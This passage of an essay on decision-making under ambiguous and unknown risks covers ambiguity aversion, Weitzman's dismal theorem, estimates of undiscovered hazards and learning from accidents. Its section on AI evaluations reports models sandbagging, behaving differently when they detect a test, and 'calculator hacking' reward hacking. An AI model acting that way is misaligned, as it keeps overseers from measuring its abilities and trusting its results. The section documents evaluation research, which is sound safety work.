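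All of these prices were for hypothetical contracts, but later surveys of insurance professionals also consistently found higher prices when the odds were ambiguous. The effect depends on how likely the loss is. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to set prices both as insurers and as customers. In both roles, people were averse to ambiguity when a loss was unlikely. This aversion shrank as the loss became more likely, and customers eventually preferred ambiguous odds, perhaps because someone who expects to lose can hope the estimate is wrong.

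An insurer's extra charge also reflects concerns that other people may not share. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that managers' careers suffer if their company becomes insolvent, and that an underwriter may add a margin for uncertainty without realising that the actuary has already added one. One actuary multiplied an expected loss of $35,000 by a "conf factor" of 1.25 because the odds were ambiguous. If an underwriter then did the same, the two margins together would raise the price by 56% with no change in the evidence.

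### Three rules for choosing

In an invented example, risk A has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. Risk B's chance is either 0% every year or 2% every year. Nobody knows which, and the evidence favours neither. Economists have developed several rules for comparing risks like these.

Under expected utility, the standard rule, people average over everything they are unsure about, including the odds. The chance of a disaster from B in the first year is ½ × 0% + ½ × 2%, or 1%. If the disasters are equally bad, A and B are equally bad for that year.

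Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. Under it, people list all the probabilities they consider credible, work out the expected result under each, and judge the option by the worst of these. Someone following the rule would treat B as if its chance were 2%, which makes it twice as bad as A. The rule also produces the typical choices with Ellsberg's urn. At worst, bet II has no chance of winning and bet III has 1 chance in 3, so bets I and IV are better. Sunstein's principle is broadly similar, but he limits it to catastrophes with unknowable odds.

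The maxmin rule gives no weight to how plausible the worst case is. If the evidence made it 99% likely that B was harmless, someone who still kept 2% on the list would judge B exactly as before. How people judge a risk under this rule therefore depends heavily on which probabilities they put on the list.

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a "smooth" model that avoids this problem. People calculate the expected utility under each possible probability, adjust each result with a curve φ, and then average the adjusted results using weights μ(p) for how plausible each probability is:

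value = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected utility if the probability is p)

If φ is a straight line, the model is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, the person is ambiguity-averse, and the more sharply it curves, the closer the model gets to the maxmin rule. Suppose someone squares the expected loss, measured in percentage points. A then scores 1² = 1 and B scores (0² + 2²)/2 = 2, so B is as bad as a known risk of √2%, or about 1.4%. A different curve would give a different answer, and the hazard itself doesn't determine which curve is right.

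Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, think economists shouldn't treat Ellsberg's choices as rational. They object that the "beliefs" in models of ambiguity aversion lack a useful method of updating. In an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they argued that accepting the choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information and caring about sunk costs.

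Ellsberg's urn can illustrate both kinds of behaviour. Someone who follows the maxmin rule values bet IV (black or yellow) at about $67 and bet III (red or yellow) at about $33. Suppose somebody offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black, and she prefers red because the urn might contain no black balls. Hearing the answer would therefore lead her to choose bet III, which she considers worse than bet IV. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to $33 not to hear it.

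She could avoid the problem by deciding in advance to stick with black. But once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, her choice between red and black would depend on whether her original bet had included yellow. That can no longer affect her winnings, so she would be reasoning like someone who finishes a bad meal because it was expensive.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices as a sensible habit of suspicion that people mistakenly apply to a fair experiment. In real life, when one person doesn't know the odds, somebody else often does and may be taking advantage. Reinsurers protect themselves against this when they refuse to cover risks that the customer may know more about.

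A reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of these objections don't apply to quite a few newer models, and that the urns aren't the best example of why a reasonable person might be sensitive to ambiguity. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, still described the debate as heated. The objection about information is the most serious one for risk policy, because a rule that sometimes makes learning undesirable is an odd basis for a regulator's caution about poorly understood technologies.

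### When the average is the same but the harm is not

A and B have equal expected utility only for a single exposure. The comparison changes when people face the risks repeatedly or when many people face them at once.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in the first year | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of disasters in 100 years | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one disaster in 100 years | 63% | 43% |
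| Chance of disaster in the next year, after 100 safe years | 1% | 0.23% |
| Failures if 1,000 units face the risk at once | About 10 | None or about 20 |

Over 100 years, the chance of avoiding disaster under A is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Under B it is about 57%, the average of 100% if the hazard isn't real and 0.98^100, or about 13%, if it is. Both risks cause one disaster on average, but B's disasters are concentrated in the half of cases where the hazard is real. If a single disaster would end everything, B is the better risk.

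People also learn about B as they live with it. If they get through 100 years safely, the probability that B is the 2% kind falls from 50% to about 12%. A's chance of a disaster stays at 1% after the same safe record, because everybody already knew its odds. Experience can therefore make an ambiguous risk less worrying than one with known odds, but only if the hazard stays the same. The change is also very slow, since one safe year lowers the 50% only to about 49.5%.

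With 1,000 units, ambiguity can make things worse. Suppose a fault in a shared design might give every unit a 2% chance of failing, and each failure injures one person. If the local hospital can treat 15 of these patients at a time, injuries will exceed its capacity about 5% of the time under A and about 42% of the time under B. If total harm grows with the square of the number of failures, B's expected harm is nearly twice A's (about 210 compared with 110). An insurer with no special dislike of ambiguity may therefore still charge more for it.

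Unknown odds make a risk worse when losses grow faster than the number of failures, and less bad when losses grow more slowly. For example, if the first few failures do most of the damage by making everyone lose trust in a product, it is better to have a 50% chance of no failures than to be almost certain of about ten.

### What it is worth to find out

Ambiguity also matters to people who don't dislike it, because research into which kind of risk B is may change what they should do about B. More research on the yearly chance of A can't change what they should do, since everybody already knows that chance.

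Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million, so A and B each have an expected cost of $1 million in the first year. A safeguard costing $1.2 million a year would prevent the disaster completely, but without more information it isn't worth buying for either risk. If a test could show which kind of risk B is, it would have a 50% chance of revealing an expected cost of $2 million. People would then buy the safeguard and be $800,000 better off. The test is therefore worth up to $400,000 for the first year, and more if they can use the result for longer.

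The test is also worth $400,000 if the safeguard costs only $800,000. People would then buy the safeguard for both risks without a test, but half the time the test would show that they didn't need it for B. If the safeguard cost $2.5 million, nobody would buy it whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. Research is most valuable when people are close to undecided about what to do.

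An imperfect test is still worth something. In the case of the $1.2 million safeguard, a test that detected the 2% kind of risk only 70% of the time and never gave a false alarm would be worth $280,000. A clean result would still leave about a 23% chance that the risk was the 2% kind.

This is probably the best argument for giving poorly understood risks extra attention. It holds even if unfamiliar models are no more dangerous on average than familiar ones. It also supports Heim and Koessler's preference for using compute thresholds to trigger closer examination.

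### Catastrophes with no known limit

So far the size of the disaster has been fixed. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst case is. He called his result the "dismal theorem", and it doesn't require people to dislike ambiguity. The argument has five steps:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman measures future consumption C as a share of today's and sets the value of an extra unit at C^(−η), where η measures how averse people are to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much.
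2. To find what people should pay now for a guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future, we average C^(−η) over all possible futures and discount the result.
3. If the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and people know how wide it is, then extreme collapses are so improbable that this average is finite.
4. In practice people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in the estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of an extreme collapse shrinks much more slowly as the collapse gets worse.
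5. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially with the size of the collapse, while its probability falls more slowly than that. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations people have, so long as the number is finite.

Weitzman doesn't think anyone should pay an infinite amount. He adds a floor below which consumption can't fall, and sets it using the amount that society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. Economists use a similar figure, the value of a statistical life, for an individual's chance of dying. Under the theorem, the amount worth paying is finite for any particular value placed on society's survival, but it grows without limit as that value rises. It may depend heavily on a number that nobody knows.

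One of Weitzman's examples has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. He sets η at 2 and values civilisation at 1,000 times yearly consumption per person. Utility is then 1,001 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's level, and death counts as zero. Today's utility is 1,000, and the 0.5% chance of losing it reduces expected utility to 995. A certain fall in consumption to a sixth of today's level would also reduce utility to 995, so people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the danger. If we value civilisation at 100 times consumption, the same calculation gives 33%.

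Weitzman applied the theorem to global warming. He assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually give a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He based these numbers on 22 published studies, plus an allowance for gases released by thawing soils and similar effects. He called them "unbelievably crude" and argued that this was a reason to take the worst outcomes more seriously. The later research on climate sensitivity that Ord describes makes such extreme warming look less likely, although it doesn't cover everything in Weitzman's broader measure.

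William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His draft paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops this reply with the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners who ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years might decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They could then include earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000 years, and so on. Usually the safe distance soon stops changing much. In a situation like the one in the dismal theorem, it would keep growing to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, and there would be no best rule.

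Nordhaus objects to Weitzman's utility function because it implies that people would spend enormous sums to prevent total ruin, however unlikely. They would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of this kind. He also thinks that Weitzman exaggerated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper estimates of separate studies instead of combining their evidence. He argues that ice-core data limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C.

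Weitzman had anticipated some of this, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm the highest possible temperature would do. Any limit on the harm makes the answer finite, but the answer can still be enormous and depend on where the analyst put the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model.

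Nordhaus also looked at how often economies have collapsed. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He used an exponent to measure how quickly such falls become rarer as they get larger. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4. If his exponents describe cumulative frequencies, as they seem to, η would need to be only 3, which is still higher than Weitzman's 2.

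For falls of more than 70%, however, he estimated the exponent at only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme cases all came from Liberia. That estimate is too close to 2 to settle the question for the worst collapses, which are the ones that matter here. National economies since 1950 are also a poor guide to a disaster that affects every country at once, since no country could then rely on outside help.

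Nordhaus's most useful point for policy may be that the theorem doesn't include any policies. A fat tail is a reason to act only if some available action would make it thinner. For example, if nobody can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, their severity shouldn't affect what we spend on preventing smaller ones.

Weitzman's own comparisons also suggest that a newer hazard is not necessarily more dangerous. He worried less about asteroids than about climate change, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. He also worried less about genetically modified crops, though they were much newer than the burning of fossil fuels. He reasoned that evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, so an artificial crop is unlikely to outcompete wild plants. He admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". If he was right, the worst case for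 modified crops was better understood than the worst case for climate change, even though people had known about climate change for decades.

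## How risks become known and how much stays unseen

To compare known risks with unknown ones, people need some idea of how much they have failed to find. That depends partly on how they looked, because they learn about risks through accidents, near misses, tests, theory and other people's reports, and each of these sources tends to miss particular kinds of hazard.

### Routes to knowledge

An accident is the clearest evidence that a hazard is real, but by then somebody has been hurt. People also have to connect the harm with its cause, which is easy when a boiler explodes and hard when workers fall ill twenty years after breathing a dust. Some disasters are so rare that none has yet happened to reveal the hazard.

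A near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, recommends studying near misses because staff can learn what prevented the harm as well as what nearly caused it. The guidelines also cite Heinrich's ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and 1 major one, which people came to call a law although it was only an estimate. A single ratio is unlikely to fit every hazard, since a leaking steam valve may cause many small burns before a serious one, while a tower can collapse without injuring anyone beforehand. A low number of near misses is therefore weak evidence that no disaster is coming.

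People also learn nothing from near misses if nobody reports them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Testers can look for a hazard before it hurts anyone, but they mostly find what they set out to measure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. Standard safety benchmarks cover harms people have already defined, so the team explores unfamiliar uses of new models and builds tests for any new kinds of harm it finds.

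Theory can reveal a danger before anybody has built the thing that would cause it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes how developers do this with threat modelling. They start either with a possible catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and ask how AI could contribute to it, or with something a model can do, and ask how it could lead to harm. They then trace the steps in between. This method misses whatever the analysts don't imagine, and it can produce convincing accounts of dangers that aren't real.

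Reports from others are usually the easiest way for a developer to learn about risks, but a developer that relies on them misses whatever its sources missed or withheld. The Forum describes disclosure between developers as voluntary.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. So we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

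The limit may be far above the true rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, which can make these effects look more common than they are. For a subgroup of 60 patients, for example, the limit is 5% even if the drug is harmless.

The rule can also give false reassurance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers would notice only half of all failures, 300 clean tests put the limit at about 2%, not 1%. The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 tests are rewordings of ten questions and the system always handles rewordings of the same question alike, the testers have only ten results, and the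 limit rises to about 26%. When the system gains a new capability, the limit may no longer hold, because the tests were run before the system changed.

Testing alone cannot practically show that a failure rate is very low. Koessler and colleagues cite a limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. To show that an aircraft meets this limit, engineers would need about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Even 100 million flight-hours without a catastrophic failure show only that an aircraft type's rate is probably below 30 per billion flight-hours.

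Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone considers every possible failure rate equally plausible, then sees a program run for *s* hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *s*/(*s* + *t*). After 10,000 hours without failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 10,000. Its chance of failing during the next ten-hour flight is about 1 in 1,000, whereas the aviation limit allows 1 in 100 million.

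Engineers can reach a much lower figure if they were already confident in the program before the test, but then most of their confidence comes from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined other possible sources of confidence, including good engineering practice and the rate at which earlier faults had disappeared. They concluded that even all this evidence together could not establish the reliability that the most critical systems required. A program may well be that reliable without anyone being able to show it.

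This partly supports the idea that familiar products are less worrying, since wide use builds up a record that no laboratory could match. But the record helps only if people would have noticed the failures and the product and its uses stay roughly the same.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers know how to recognise. People can use the pattern of past discoveries to estimate the risk of failures that nobody has thought of. I. J. Good published the standard method for this in 1953, building on wartime work with Alan Turing.

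Suppose investigators have recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next incident has a 30/200, or 15%, chance of being a type nobody has recorded. The estimate comes from treating each recorded incident as if it were the next one after the other 199. In 30 of the 200 cases, its type doesn't appear among the others.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the average squared error of this estimate is about 0.62/*n* for *n* incidents in the least favourable case. With 200 incidents, the typical error is therefore at most about 6 percentage points. A margin guaranteed to hold 95% of the time, whatever the mix of incidents, is much wider. It is 36 points for 200 incidents and nearly 4 points for 20,000, according to a formula that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes from earlier work.

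The method assumes that past and future incidents are independent draws from the same mix. If a company gives its chatbot the ability to spend money, the record of past incidents is little help in predicting what will go wrong next. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort incidents into types. If an investigator merges similar types and only 10 types still have a single incident, the estimate falls to 5%, even though the system is as dangerous as before.

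Software engineers have used the method for some time. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to make it fail. The result covers only vulnerabilities the fuzzing tool can detect.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can decide when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates the ordinary estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. The researchers therefore constructed an upper limit that remains valid whenever the developer stops. The calculation resembles a gambler repeatedly betting that new types of failure have become rare. She wins a little on each test session that reveals nothing new and loses on each session that does. If she becomes rich enough, new types of failure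 probably are rare.

The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions of people using AI agents to write software. An AI judge identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 types. They then simulated testing by drawing sessions at random. At first, a session had about a 15% chance of containing a new type of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance had fallen below 10%.

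The developer could reduce the amount of careful checking by having a cheaper, less accurate labeller examine most sessions. In one version of the method, this cut the number of checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943. Whether the savings justify waiting for the extra sessions depends on how valuable the information is.

A 10% limit is little comfort if any of the new failures could be serious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much harm a failure does, and that no amount of sampling can put a limit on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage. This is close to Weitzman's problem. Li and colleagues can adjust for differences between the test tasks and the tasks users will bring, but only if they know what those differences are.

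### Comparing two searches

Another approach is to compare the findings of separate teams. Ecologists use the same technique, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in a plant and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is 60. The teams have found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 remain unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 20.

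| Hazards found by both teams | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 28 | 43 | 42 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams work from the same checklist, they may agree on 28 hazards, and the estimate of how many remain unfound drops to 1. Agreement between like-minded reviewers can therefore be mistaken for evidence of a thorough search. If the teams instead divide the plant between them, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high.

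If there were also 70 hazards that neither team's methods could reveal, the teams would still report 40, 30 and 20, and the formula would still give 60. So capture–recapture is best at counting hazards of the kinds people can already find. Even for ordinary inspections of software documents, suitable estimates require at least four inspectors, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014).

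### What survival can show

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit for this risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so they consider it almost certain that the risk is lower. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, a rate at which humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving. The rule of three, applied to 200,000 years without extinction, gives a similar limit of about 1 in 67,000.

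If the longer history of the whole genus *Homo* is the right record, the probable upper limit on the annual risk falls to 1 in 870,000. Ord's own estimate for natural hazards is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year.

This limit covers every natural hazard that has been present throughout, including any that scientists have never identified. An unidentified risk can therefore be known to be small, which counts against treating a hazard as dangerous because it is new to science. The hazard's own age matters instead, and hazards that people created recently have short records. By the rule of three, about 80 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are consistent with a yearly risk of up to almost 4%, and a technology that appeared last year has hardly any record.

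Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had already described a problem with this kind of evidence in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). ("Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the AI company.) People can't find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing, so they may underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

Suppose a giant eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. There was therefore a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survived. Among the histories in which people survive, only 5/55, or about 9%, include an eruption. People who took their own history as typical would estimate the chance of an eruption at 9%, when it was 50%. This error is larger for deadlier eruptions.

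Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged that the objection was unlikely to affect their limits. They also found the limits consistent with extinction rates among mammals and with the lifespans of earlier human species. That comparison is useful because we can observe the extinction of another species.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) and denies that the historical record is biased in this way. The eruption example helps show why someone might agree. Suppose we don't know whether the eruption had a 50% chance of happening or no chance at all. If it had no chance, we were certain to be here with no eruption in our past. If it had a 50% chance, the probability of that outcome was 50%. So the clean record favours the safer theory by 2 to 1, just as it would for a hazard that killed nobody.

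If we take our existence for granted, the dangerous theory would leave us with a clean record 50/55, or 91%, of the time, so the record favours the safer theory by only 1.1 to 1. This calculation ignores that the dangerous theory also made our existence less likely. Philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence of this kind, but it seems reasonable to count it unless there is a particular reason not to. The shadow is a serious concern only for hazards that hardly anyone would survive, and not for hazards such as floods or factory fires, which people can easily observe.

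### What AI evaluations miss

An AI evaluation records what a model did under particular conditions. Its result depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools and other methods testers use to bring out a model's abilities. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the research organisation METR found in 2024 that, on certain tasks requiring a model to act over many steps, changing the elicitation made much more difference than moving from one model version to the next. An older model given better tools may therefore do things its original testers never saw, even without retraining.

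A particular score can be too high or too low, but testers who fail to draw out an ability will understate it. Collman and colleagues say that several companies' safety frameworks nevertheless treat measured performance as the most a model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

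A model may also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. In the first phase of an experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors trying to identify the sandbagging models misjudged all but one of the models they examined. Results like these show that evaluations can understate capability, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers would need to know each model's true capability, which they usually know only when they have built the model to hide it.

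Even honest models tested under realistic conditions can surprise their developers, because users send far more queries than testers do. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer to 1 query in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing this, while a million queries after release will produce about ten dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests that had revealed none. They estimated how often each query would produce a bad answer if someone asked it repeatedly. The highest of these rates rose in a regular way as they added queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

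Some of the forecasting errors were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. The method's forecast for the single riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The researchers also had to specify the behaviour in advance. They could forecast how often a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, for example, but not that it would do something nobody had thought to check.

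OpenAI has tried to search directly for unlisted behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation. An automated auditor then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the kinds already listed. After the release, the company repeats the counts on real traffic to check its predictions.

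The method also makes it harder for models to detect that they are being tested. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and conventional evaluations often contain clues that they are tests. In the simulated conversations, models showed signs of detecting a test at rates much closer to those in real use.

OpenAI's researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They found that the method would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. Calculator hacking was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it instead of doing what its developers intended. Because the researchers found this in hindsight, it is weaker evidence than a discovery made before release.

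Williams and colleagues had already discovered and named calculator hacking, and built a way to count it, when they forecast its rate in GPT-5.4. They still underestimated it by a factor of about 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measuring 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behave. They estimate that if the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

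Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. This is modest evidence that known risks carry over predictably from one model to the next. But when a rate changed by at least half, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases, so past rates are a poor guide when a model's behaviour changes substantially.

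The search for new misbehaviour also had limits. The researchers aimed to detect any unlisted misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high requires around 100,000 clean conversations and an auditor that misses nothing. Misbehaviour below that rate could still occur up to 3,000 times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. The main study also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding product, so the search could have missed misbehaviour that arises mainly in those settings.

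The Frontier Model Forum reports that some other developers look for unlisted risks by studying how people use their models after release or by consulting experts in fields that their safety frameworks don't yet cover. Outsiders can do some of this work too. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection called WildChat, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

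## Whether harm falls after a risk is discovered

Researchers can use accident records to test whether harm falls after people discover a hazard. Each accident reveals a hazard, and researchers can count how often accidents happen afterwards.

### What organisations learn from their own failures

Rocket launches suit this kind of study because failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. They estimated that organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail on their next launch than those that hadn't, while past successes seemed to make little difference.

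The lessons of failure also lasted longer. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge keeps fading at these rates, half the benefit is gone after about six years for a failure and about eight months for a success. Nobody measured this knowledge directly, and the percentages are estimates from a statistical model of how quickly an old launch stops affecting new ones.

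The airline industry has many more operators to compare. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) covers all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. It compares each airline's yearly rate with its record over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight and adjusting for the airline's size, age and profits. Each additional recent event was followed by about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, which is only 1% of the average rate of about 4.

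The variety of past events mattered more. Airlines whose recent events had unusually varied causes (one standard deviation above average) later had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference of roughly 40% of the average rate. An airline executive told the researchers how this can happen. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the drive covers on two engines. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline realised that in both cases people had been rushing to get a flight out on time.

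Haunschild and Sullivan also tested whether airlines stop repeating the same type of error, which is the closest any of these studies comes to following a hazard after its discovery. They sorted causes into 23 types. Airlines that had made more errors of one type generally didn't make fewer of that type later. But for accidents with a single cause, each earlier error was followed by about 16% fewer errors of the same type. So airlines seem to learn to avoid repeating simple accidents, but not accidents with several causes.

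*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* uses random data to explain a serious objection to the usual way of measuring this learning. Suppose an organisation never learns and fails 1% of the time by chance. If we divide its attempts into runs that each start just after one failure and end with the next, the failure in every completed run comes last, when the organisation has accumulated the most successes. A model that counts past successes and past failures separately will therefore tend to make it look as if successes raise the chance of failure and failures lower it. In 1,000 sets of random data, such a model very often showed statistically significant learning where none had occurred.

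The paper then applies the usual method to American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. Surgical centres appeared to learn from patients who died within a day of the operation, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data built to resemble the records. A better method looks only at recent failures. By that measure, the risk for a centre's next patient rose by 0.7 percentage points after a death, from a little over 1%, perhaps because the original problem was still there.

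Madsen and Desai's rocket study is particularly open to this objection because it counts cumulative successes and failures, and its main finding is the same pattern that appears in random data. The airline study is less exposed because it uses a three-year window, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends. The random data don't refute either study, since the models differ in detail, but they make the size of the learning effect quite uncertain.

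The long-term decline in accident rates is much clearer. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, and Alaska Airlines' from 95.5 to 3.3. Aircraft, navigation and regulation all improved over those years, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the decline came from learning from accidents.

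Success also leaves people with fewer failures to learn from. In commercial aviation, accidents and serious incidents have become so rare that the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) wants airlines to study ordinary flights as well. If people forget old lessons and have few new accidents to learn from, a very safe organisation could slowly become less safe. Organisations could also learn from near misses, but strategy+business reports that those in the rocket study learned poorly from them.

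### Learning from other people's failures

The evidence on vicarious learning is mixed, and it depends on the kind of company.

In the airline study, the industry's accumulated experience had no clear effect on airlines as a whole. It seemed to help generalist airlines, which fly many types of aircraft, but not specialists, which fly few, even though the specialists had more room to improve. They had 7.4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.8 for the generalists. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists may face more pressure from regulators and are more likely to have departments that analyse industry data. But they measured experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown, which rises every year along with improvements in technology, so the benefit to generalists may owe little to studying other airlines' accidents.

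For railroads, the effect depended on how a company was doing against its own goals. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to, and more from other railroads' operations and accidents when the rate was further away. A company satisfied with its safety may thus pay little attention to what happens elsewhere, even if its standards are low. The study used a model similar to the one that produces false learning in random data, so its results call for the same caution as those of the rocket study.

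Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that American banks were more likely to survive after other institutions nearby had failed or nearly failed. Distant failures helped less, presumably because bankers heard less about them or found them less relevant. Near-failures helped more than failures, perhaps because a bank that recovers shows others what works. A local failure could also help the remaining banks by removing a competitor, but that wouldn't explain why near-failures helped more. The study measured whether banks survived, not whether their customers or the public came to less harm.

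Earlier missile failures did not prevent a similar failure at SpaceX. An article in The Space Review describes how a Thor missile ran into its own payload after separation because its engine still had leftover thrust. Much the same had already happened with an Atlas missile. About 40 years later, SpaceX's third Falcon 1 rocket failed when residual thrust from a new engine pushed the first stage into the second. SpaceX made the easy fix of lengthening the delay before separation only after losing this rocket. Its next launch, less than two months later, reached orbit.

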